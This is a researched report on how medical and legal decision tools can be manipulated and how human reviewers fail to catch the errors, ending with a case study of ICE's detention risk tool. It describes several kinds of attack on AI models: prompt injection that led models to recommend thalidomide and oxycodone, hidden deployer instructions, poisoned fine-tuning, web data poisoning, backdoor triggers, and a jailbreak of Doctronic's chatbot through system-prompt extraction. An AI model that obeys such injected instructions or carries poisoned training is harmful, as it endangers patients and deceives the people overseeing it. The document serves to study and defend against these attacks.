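An attacker can use prompt injection against a language model. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations between a patient and a model in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025). The study covered 12 situations, such as a diabetic asking about treatment, a patient with a bad cough, and a pregnant woman with nausea. In each, the researchers chose an unsuitable product in advance and tried to get the model to recommend it. The products included red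 ginseng, the opioid oxycodone and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

The researchers tested three small, cheap models of a kind that health services with little money might use: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each model through each situation three times with hidden text added to the patient's message and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. In the milder cases, the hidden text used the patient's own details to make the product seem reasonable. In the most dangerous ones, it contained invented studies or guidelines.

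The models recommended the chosen product in 102 of the 108 conversations with hidden text, or 94.4%, compared with 4 of the 108 without it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so every time with hidden text, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations. When the researchers then had the patient ask about safety and request follow-up advice, the bad recommendation persisted in 69% of conversations.

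The 94.4% combines mistakes of very different seriousness, since recommending ginseng to a diabetic counts the same as recommending thalidomide to a pregnant woman. In the thalidomide case, Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times, and the other two models recommended the drug all six times.

Lee and colleagues also tried the thalidomide case on three flagship models, using simulated malicious code in the patient's browser to add the hidden text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None of them recommended it without the hidden text. These 15 runs of a single case show that the attack could work on the best models of October 2025, but not how often it would work across medical questions.

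Developers have since released newer models, and it's unclear how well these would resist such attacks, because the published medical tests cover older ones. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (published July 2026), tested four models from 2025 or earlier. They showed the models 100 clips of surgery and asked, for example, whether there was bleeding or whether a sponge was visible. Misleading text in the prompt cut the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%. A false caption displayed throughout the video cut it to 50%.

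Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes output a warning that the caption didn't match the video. The accuracy of its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell further under the same attacks, to 26% with misleading text and 22% with the caption. That is some evidence of progress between versions, but a model that is wrong half the time under attack still isn't safe to rely on in an operating theatre.

### Hidden instructions and poisoned training

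A company that builds a medical assistant on top of someone else's model usually gives the model standing instructions that doctors and patients never see. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested what a dishonest company could do in that position. They used notes on real intensive-care patients, with names removed, and tried to make models advise against the Covid-19 vaccine, recommend a dangerous combination of drugs and order unnecessary tests.

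The researchers first added a malicious instruction to the model's hidden instructions. In a second method, they used fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on new examples, in this case examples with harmful answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation for about 200 test patients.

| Recommendation | Unaltered model | With a hidden instruction | After poisoned fine-tuning |
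|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88% | 6% | 20% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| CT scan | 64% | 90% | 92% |
| MRI scan | 30% | 94% | 97% |

The results with a hidden instruction are not very surprising, since developers train these models to follow the instructions of whoever deploys them. The method is dangerous because the user can't see the instruction and the model gives a fluent medical reason for its advice. Practice Fusion was in a similar position to the deployer when it designed its opioid alert. A supplier could do the same with a language model by writing one sentence, and a sceptical doctor would have no fixed pop-up to compare with the guidelines.

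Newer models were not reliably safer. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, was easier to corrupt than the older Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4.

Poisoned fine-tuning also had little effect on ordinary test scores, so a hospital that checked only exam scores would have accepted the poisoned models too. On MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored between 79% and 81%, while versions with clean fine-tuning scored between 80% and 82%.

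Comparing a suspect model with others might not reveal tampering either, because models' recommendations vary so much anyway. Without tampering, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every test patient, while the largest Llama 2 model recommended it for only 8%. A supplier whose assistant advised against vaccination could plausibly blame the choice of model.

However, the poisoning in this study was heavy. Its effect grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about three-quarters. A supplier who controls the whole training set could poison that much of the data, but a clerk who slipped in a few false records probably couldn't.

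Alber and colleagues tested whether an outsider could poison a model through the web, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models, by inserting AI-written medical misinformation of the sort that an attacker could hide on web pages, where human visitors would not see it but programs that collect training data would pick it up. Corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that level. The usual medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, but a fact-checking program that the team built caught about 92% of the harmful content.

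The attack is larger than that percentage suggests. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a Llama 2 model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), would take 40,000 articles. At 0.001% of the training data, that is 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. Writing the articles with AI would cost less than $100. The attacker would still have to get them online where a developer would collect them, and past any filtering.

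Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model, however large the training set. In their illustration, an insider plants 250 images among a million, and a hospital's model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that some tasks required poisoning three-quarters of the examples, but the attacks probably differ in kind. A backdoor only has to teach the model one rare association, which few other examples contradict, whereas changing a model's usual advice requires outweighing all the examples of good advice.

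The 250-image case and the review's eight attack scenarios are hypothetical, and Abtahi and colleagues claim no more than medium confidence in any of the eight. Their estimate that a hospital would typically need 6 to 12 months to notice such an attack is also projected rather than measured from real cases.

Most of this poisoning would mislead everyone who asked about a subject, so it is poorly suited to harming one person. It can also spread further than the attacker intends. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) reports that inserting a single false medical claim into a model affected its answers to related questions. An attacker targeting one person would want to avoid this, because each extra wrong answer gives someone another chance to notice the tampering.

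A backdoor would allow a more precise attack. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), researchers poisoned a language model for breast-cancer records so that it misbehaved when a trigger word appeared. An accomplice could target one patient by adding such a word to that patient's notes.

### The test of Doctronic's chatbot

All of these studies used models in a laboratory. In January 2026 the security company Mindgard tried to manipulate a medical chatbot that was already open to the public. The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription-renewal pilot. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits commercially when a test finds something alarming.

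Mindgard's method was a form of jailbreaking. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review from October 2026, uses that term for users' attempts to get around a model's safeguards, for instance through role-play or unusual phrasing. The researchers first got the chatbot to reveal parts of its hidden instructions, including the date its knowledge ended, and then fed it fake announcements from after that date. As a result, the chatbot accepted that regulators had suspended Covid-19 vaccines, described methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic" and tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* in March 2026.

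Mindgard told Axios that it had reported the problem on January 23 and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on January 27 to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed the second report too.

Doctronic replied that the test had little to do with prescribing. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, its co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that the Utah system is structured differently from the public chatbot. It takes the drug from the patient's medical record, can only renew existing prescriptions, and covers a fixed list of drugs that includes no controlled substances. It also checks doses against outside databases and refers anything unusual to a physician. Getting the chatbot to name a higher dose of OxyContin would therefore not produce a prescription.

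Utah's Office of AI Policy also said that Mindgard's findings didn't reflect the system used in the pilot. It said it had already known about this type of risk and had required several layers of safeguards, including review by physicians. Doctronic employs those physicians.

If the company's description is accurate, it answers the most alarming finding. But Mindgard didn't test the Utah system, and its founder, Peter Garraghan, said it couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed. The reassurances come from the company that sells the software and the office that set up the pilot. An independent test of the pilot would be much better evidence than either side's account.

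Even on the public chatbot, the researchers changed only the answers in their own session, which Pavelle said had no effect on other users. To harm another patient through the Utah system, an abuser would more likely have to falsify the patient's medical record, since the software identifies the drug from that record. The false entry would then have to pass a check against the state's prescription database.

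By July, the pilot's critics also included Utah's medical board, which wanted it stopped, Constantin reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). Utah had waived rules that would have barred the software from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

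### From a false result to a harmed patient

For tampering to hurt a patient, the attacker must gain access, the false result must be convincing, and nobody must discover it before the harm is done. Most of these experiments measured only whether the result was convincing. Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious code was already running in the patient's browser, and Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the model's instructions or training. The 94.4% success rate in the *JAMA Network Open* study is therefore the chance that an attack works once the attacker has access. If only one attempt in 20 gained access, the overall rate would be below 5%. Nobody has good figures for how often attempts would gain access, and an insider may not need to break in.

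The experiments also leave out later steps in real care. A patient whose chatbot recommends thalidomide or oxycodone can't get the drug unless a prescriber and a pharmacist agree. Automation bias might keep them from objecting, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations included no clinician who could object. But in one of their scenarios, a model recommends red ginseng as a cancer treatment. Because ginseng needs no prescription, a patient who believed that advice could delay proper treatment without any professional knowing.

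In the CT-GAN trial, the radiologists had to reach a diagnosis from only the scan, whereas a hospital would normally also have the patient's symptoms, earlier scans and blood tests. A biopsy of an added tumour would find no cancer, but the patient would already have gone through a period of fear and an invasive procedure. Mirsky and colleagues point out that the fear alone may be enough for an attacker who wants a politician to resign.

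Removing a tumour from a scan is more dangerous than adding one, because a clear scan gives doctors less reason to order the tests that would expose the forgery. Asking another radiologist to read the same file probably wouldn't help, since the three in the trial largely agreed about the altered scans. The patient would need a new scan that the attacker couldn't reach, or a doctor who took the symptoms seriously despite the clear result.

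## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

The usual reply to fears of manipulation is that a person makes the final decision and can reject a bad recommendation. Researchers have tested this by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Reviewers can fail by accepting bad advice, which is called automation bias, or by rejecting good advice. Both failures matter, because a doctor who ignored every recommendation could not be misled by a false one but would gain nothing from the software.

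### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

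*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also always saw a suggestion, so we don't know how well they would have done without one.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how mammogram readers responded to real mistakes by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and again with it six weeks later. In 14 cases the product had missed a cancer. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, and eye-tracking showed that they searched the images less thoroughly when they used it. In another 14 cases the product had flagged healthy tissue, but the readers correctly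 cleared more of these women with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

Errors from language models mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% chose to look, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians offered normal recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered the versions with errors scored 73.3%. The gap was probably about twice as large on the three cases with errors, since the other three contained none.

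In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on invented breast patients, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Some of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Junior residents did much worse when the estimate was wrong, but residents in their last years of training did hardly any worse.

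| Study and reviewers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: junior residents, choosing the next step in care | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: senior residents, same task | 90.7% | 89.3% |

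*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial with pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. The errors were the model's own, and nobody had chosen them to mislead the pathologists.

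These figures all depend on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), researchers reached different conclusions about reliance on the AI from the same participants, images and AI answers when they replaced public labels with radiologists' consensus grades.

### Doctors who reject good advice

In a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI product independently examined the mammograms of about 55,000 women. Radiologists then decided whom to call back for further tests. They called back 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate, according to the trade site DOTmed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports concerns from the trial that radiologists agreed too often with the AI's false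 flags and not often enough with its correct ones.

False alarms may explain part of this resistance. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who used software to detect bleeding in the brain, found that only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. About half said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, and 3% when it didn't, though the experiments suggest that doctors are easier to sway than they think.

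To measure how often doctors reject correct advice or accept wrong advice, researchers need to know what they would have answered alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time.

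### Judges and risk scores

The best evidence from courts is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge there decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can sign a bond without paying. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw risk scores calculated from the person's age and criminal history, and a recommendation for or against cash bail.

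The judge's decision on cash bail matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the decisions more accurate, as measured by whether people would miss court or commit new crimes if they didn't have to pay. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have attended court and committed no new crimes. The judge overruled about a quarter of the recommendations, mostly because the judge considered them too harsh, so human review did protect defendants in this experiment.

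*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the scores made decisions stricter for men rated as risky and more lenient for women. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

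A modest effect could still matter to someone who can falsify a recommendation. In the Dane County trial, when the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the recommendation was against cash bail, seeing it lowered the rate from 15% to 11%. If a false recommendation had as much influence as a genuine one, switching a defendant's recommendation to cash bail would raise the chance of cash bail by about 12 percentage points. This is a rough inference, because nobody falsified a score and a judge might notice that a harsh recommendation didn't fit a clean record.

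Judges also use AI to write. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that more than 60% of 112 US federal judges surveyed had used an AI tool in their work at least once. Judge Rodriguez, who co-wrote the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after deciding the case. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges in Pakistan to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with general training, or no assistant. Training in its use made judges more likely to adopt it. The experiment didn't vary whether the AI's answers were right, so it wasn't designed to show how many judges would notice a draft that misstated the law or the facts.

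### People checking face matches

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. A label on the screen already gave an answer, as it might at an automated passport gate, and most of the labels were right. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people in all three of Fysh and Bindemann's experiments made more mistakes when the label was wrong, although the researchers had asked them to disregard it.

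Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found the same influence in 376 volunteers, regardless of whether they believed a computer or a person had supplied the label. A false match passed on by a colleague may therefore be just as persuasive as one from a machine, so the problem isn't only excessive faith in machines.

A follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that reviewers were less accurate and relied more on the computer's decision when faces were masked, but were no less confident. The blurred or partial images that police often have to work with may have a similar effect.

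Howard and colleagues tested volunteers. Trained officers might do better, but the masks paper cites earlier research in which professional experience was unrelated to scores on standard face-matching tests. Officers' task is also probably harder than the one in these experiments, because they check the closest matches from a large gallery, where even a wrong candidate is likely to resemble the suspect.

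### What changes the failure rates

One safeguard is to have reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. This made little difference in a 2026 study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings, 30% of which the researchers had secretly moved by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases. Writing down the first judgment may still help an investigator, who could later see which decisions changed after the machine's advice appeared.

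Explanations have mixed effects. Pesapane's team also gave the radiologists heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the AI, and both error rates fell to about 17%. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last round, when they had more practice. The heatmaps also presumably came from the unaltered model, so they may not have matched the altered ratings. Someone who controlled the whole display could falsify both the ratings and the heatmaps. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice.

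A convincing explanation can make bad advice harder to reject. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the sources, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder.

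Warning reviewers that an AI system is unreliable doesn't reliably stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In a 2023 mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, giving radiologists different attitudes towards AI beforehand made no significant difference to their errors.

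Experts are usually better at resisting bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. But when experts do rely on a machine, their accuracy can suffer more. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study in which computer prompts raised cancer detection by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. Experts may also be more likely to reject good advice, as Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained people.

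There is less direct evidence on workload. People defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and a reviewer with a long queue has less time to check. AI can also add to the work. In Taib and colleagues' study, mammograms took 25 seconds to read when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more places, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

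An AI that replaces the human reviewer can also accept a wrong finding. Roy and colleagues had four AI models answer questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The model its developer ranks highest abandoned its right answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, but in 10 of 13 when it came as a quotation from a radiologist. The written reasons almost never mentioned a conflict. The tests used only 20 images and one developer's models, but they suggest that an attacker could mislead an AI reviewer by imitating a doctor.

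### Why a deliberate attacker would be harder to catch

None of these experiments tested reviewers against someone trying to get a particular decision past them, so the rest of this argument is inference. A random error may happen to be obvious, but an attacker can deliberately make an error hard to spot. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians resisted wrong answers 65% of the time overall, but 92% of the time when the answers lacked convincing sources and 35% when they had them. An attacker who always supplied a convincing source would face a resistance rate closer to 35%.

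The attacker can also keep the change small. The false estimates that senior residents resisted so well differed by 33 to 80 percentage points from those that matched expert opinion, and the residents' confidence in them fell to the bottom of the scale. Pesapane's team moved ratings by only one category, and even the most experienced radiologists followed about 30% of the altered ratings. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but a small change is likely to arouse less suspicion, and it is enough to change the decision if the patient or defendant is already close to a threshold.

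Taib and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker would be safer suppressing a warning than inventing one. Readers will at least look at a spot the software wrongly flags, but they have no reason to look anywhere when a flag is missing. An attacker who wanted a cancer to go untreated might therefore only need to stop the software from marking it, without altering the scan.

People tend to miss things that seldom occur, which also helps an attacker. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that inaccurate detection software leads them to miss more cancers. In most of these experiments between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. An attacker with one target needs only one false recommendation among thousands of honest ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision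 Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a theoretical model in which judges respond less to "high risk" labels the more often they see them. If that is right, a false label would sway a judge more if the attacker gave it to one defendant rather than hundreds.

According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI on a separate set of local cases. These tests could show whether the AI performs worse after a software update, but they probably wouldn't detect a change to one patient's result.

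An attacker with inside knowledge could also wait until a junior doctor was on duty or a court was busy. In nearly all of these experiments, only the advice was false, so a careful reviewer could find the right answer in the image or case notes. Checking these won't help if the attacker has altered them instead of the advice, as in the trial with tampered CT scans.

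## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport, its officers decide whether to hold them until their cases end. In 2013 ICE offices across the country began using software that recommends what to do with each person. On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release. ICE has confirmed the change, and a researcher has measured its effect on how many people officers released.

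### How the tool worked

Immigration detention is a civil measure, and the government justifies it by the risk that a person will abscond or endanger others. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, developed the Risk Classification Assessment to base detention decisions on those two risks. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, write that officials promised the tool would make decisions more uniform and protect people whom detention would particularly harm. They put the number of decisions made with it at 350,000 to 450,000 a year.

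The tool was a set of scoring rules written by officials, and it didn't use machine learning. An officer first recorded any "special vulnerability", such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child. The software then checked ICE's databases for anything that legally required detention, such as certain convictions. It scored the person's criminal history to produce a danger rating of low, medium or high, and scored flight risk based largely on an interview. The interview had dozens of questions and could take half an hour or more, according to papers in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a lawsuit over access to ICE's records.

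A final rule turned the two ratings into one of four recommendations: release the person, hold them unless they paid a bond, hold them without bond, or let a supervisor decide. The officer agreed or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision.

People under arrest had no hearing, no lawyer and no access to the evidence at this stage, according to a 2020 complaint published by The Intercept, *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm*. They could later ask an immigration judge for bond, but might wait weeks or months for a meaningful hearing. Evans and Koulish add that ICE kept the tool's output secret from these judges, the detainees and their lawyers.

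### How the rules became harsher

Even at first, between July 2012 and December 2013, the tool recommended release in only 0.6% of cases nationally, and ICE officers often overrode those recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). Officers overrode nearly 22% of all the tool's recommendations in the first year, but only 7.6% after ICE changed the rules in 2014, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*.

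ICE had achieved this apparent improvement partly by changing the tool to match what its officers already did. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had changed the points for some offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so that characteristics once rated as low danger became medium, and some once rated as medium later became high. ICE also changed the recommendations tied to the ratings. The tool had once referred people with two medium ratings to a supervisor, but a later version recommended detaining them without bond.

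In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE dropped nearly all the flight-risk factors and used the person's date of entry instead, because the administration had made recent arrivals a priority for deportation. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that most people with a high flight-risk rating got it automatically because they were in a fast-track deportation process. They included asylum seekers who had family in the country and good reason to attend court. In 2015, ICE also stopped the tool from recommending bond. *The Human Factor* counts 19 versions of the algorithm between 2012 and 2016, covering 1.4 million cases.

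Obtaining these rules took years. Koulish and a colleague made their first records request in 2011, and he and Evans joined in five broader ones in 2014. The department replied that it had no records describing the risk algorithms. The researchers sued, and the two sides signed a settlement the day before President Trump took office in January 2017. Under the settlement, the researchers eventually received more than 1,700 pages of rules, training material and memos, and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. They had also asked for the data that justified the choice of risk factors and their weights, but received none.

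Evans and Koulish want the whole detention system dismantled, but their account of the scoring rests on ICE's own documents, which are in a public archive at Duke University. They also found that the tool, apparently by mistake, marked some people facing deportation for domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law.

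### The measured effect of the 2017 change

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the national effect of the changes ICE made to the tool in June 2017. The tool stopped recommending release and, at the same time, began referring two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors and scoring flight risk differently. After the changes, it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

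Hausman looked for a sudden change in the release rate on June 5, when the software changed, a method called regression discontinuity in time. Comparing 2016 with 2018 would not isolate the software's effect, because a new president had taken office and ICE was arresting different people. But people whom ICE assessed just before June 5 should have been much like those it assessed just after. An effect of the software would appear as a step in the release rate, while gradual changes in arrests or attitudes would appear as a slope. The executive order behind the software change dates from January, so it alone can't easily explain a step in June.

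Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. If that drop held for a year with 350,000 assessments, ICE would have detained roughly 17,500 more people at the first decision. This figure is only a rough guide, because the estimated drop is for the period around the change.

The method can't separate changes that took effect on the same day. Hausman acknowledges that he couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the new flight-risk scores and how much from the new recommendations. If managers had also told officers that day to be stricter, the estimate would include the effect of that instruction. He had no data on race or nationality, so he couldn't tell whether the change affected some groups more than others.

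After the change, the tool recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended for release or referred, yet officers followed its detention recommendations only slightly less often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

Before ICE made the software harsher, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its recommendations to detain. This pattern differs from the simple deference to a machine that laboratory studies of reviewers have measured. Because officers rarely overruled the tool in favor of release, human review gave little protection after the change.

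### The New York figures

The figures used in court cover only ICE's New York office. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested the office's data in 2018 and had to sue to get them. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, Hausman (2020) analysed 20,433 decisions from January 2013 to September 2019 for the NYCLU. He was a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019, but the data came from ICE.

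Before June 6, 2017, about 16% of the people assessed in New York were released and another 13% could leave if they paid a bond. After that date, fewer than 2% were released and almost nobody was offered bond. Among people the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk, the share released or offered bond fell from 47% to 4%.

Averages over several years don't show when the change happened, so the table divides the same data by year. It also splits 2017 at the date of the software change, with each part calculated by subtracting the yearly figures from his totals.

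| Period, New York only | People rated low on both risks | Tool recommended release | Detained without bond, low-risk people | Detained without bond, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 44% | 60% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 35% | 60% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 76% | 92% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 58% | 94% |
| 2017, to June 5 | 155 | 148 | 79% | 96% |
| 2017, from June 6 | 89 | 0 | 96% | 98% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 97% | 99% |
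| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 96% | 98% |

The largest rise in New York came in 2015, when the tool stopped recommending bond, but other changes may have caused it. The office assessed only half as many people in 2015 as in 2014, so ICE may have been arresting people with more serious records. ICE had also just rewritten the flight-risk rules. By the spring of 2017, the office was already detaining nearly everyone. It detained at least 116 of the 148 low-risk people whom the tool recommended releasing that year.

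After the change, the tool referred most low-risk people in New York to a supervisor instead of recommending detention. In 2018 it referred 144 of the 163, and ICE released only five of the 163. Supervisors, not the software, chose detention in the referred cases. The New York data are therefore strong evidence that the office had almost stopped releasing people, but weaker evidence that the software was the reason. Hausman's national estimate is much better evidence of the software's effect.

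### The lawsuit and the settlement

The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, sued in February 2020 on behalf of people detained by the New York office. Velesaca v. Decker challenged what they called a "No-Release Policy". The first plaintiff, Jose Velesaca, had two drink-driving convictions, and an immigration judge refused him bond a few days after the case began. The lawsuit claimed only that ICE had to consider each person individually, so it didn't depend on whether he deserved release.

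ICE denied that the policy existed. A senior official in the New York office said officers still reviewed each case, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending criminal charges. Judge Hellerstein accepted in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (May 2020) that this might be so, but found that it didn't explain the change. ICE hadn't shown that the people it arrested had suddenly become more dangerous around 2017, and other evidence showed that it was arresting more people without criminal backgrounds.

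Judge Alvin Hellerstein had already granted a preliminary injunction on March 31, as Covid-19 spread, holding that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. The order barred the New York office from using stricter release practices than it had used before June 6, 2017. A return to the office's most recent practice would have changed little, because it was releasing so few people that spring.

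The plaintiffs returned to court in December 2020 to enforce the injunction, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Settlement talks followed, and in March 2022 ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case. Officers also had to consider disabilities and other vulnerabilities, record their reasons, and consider what a person could afford when setting bond. These terms, described in The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), apply to the officers' decisions and not to the software's recommendations.

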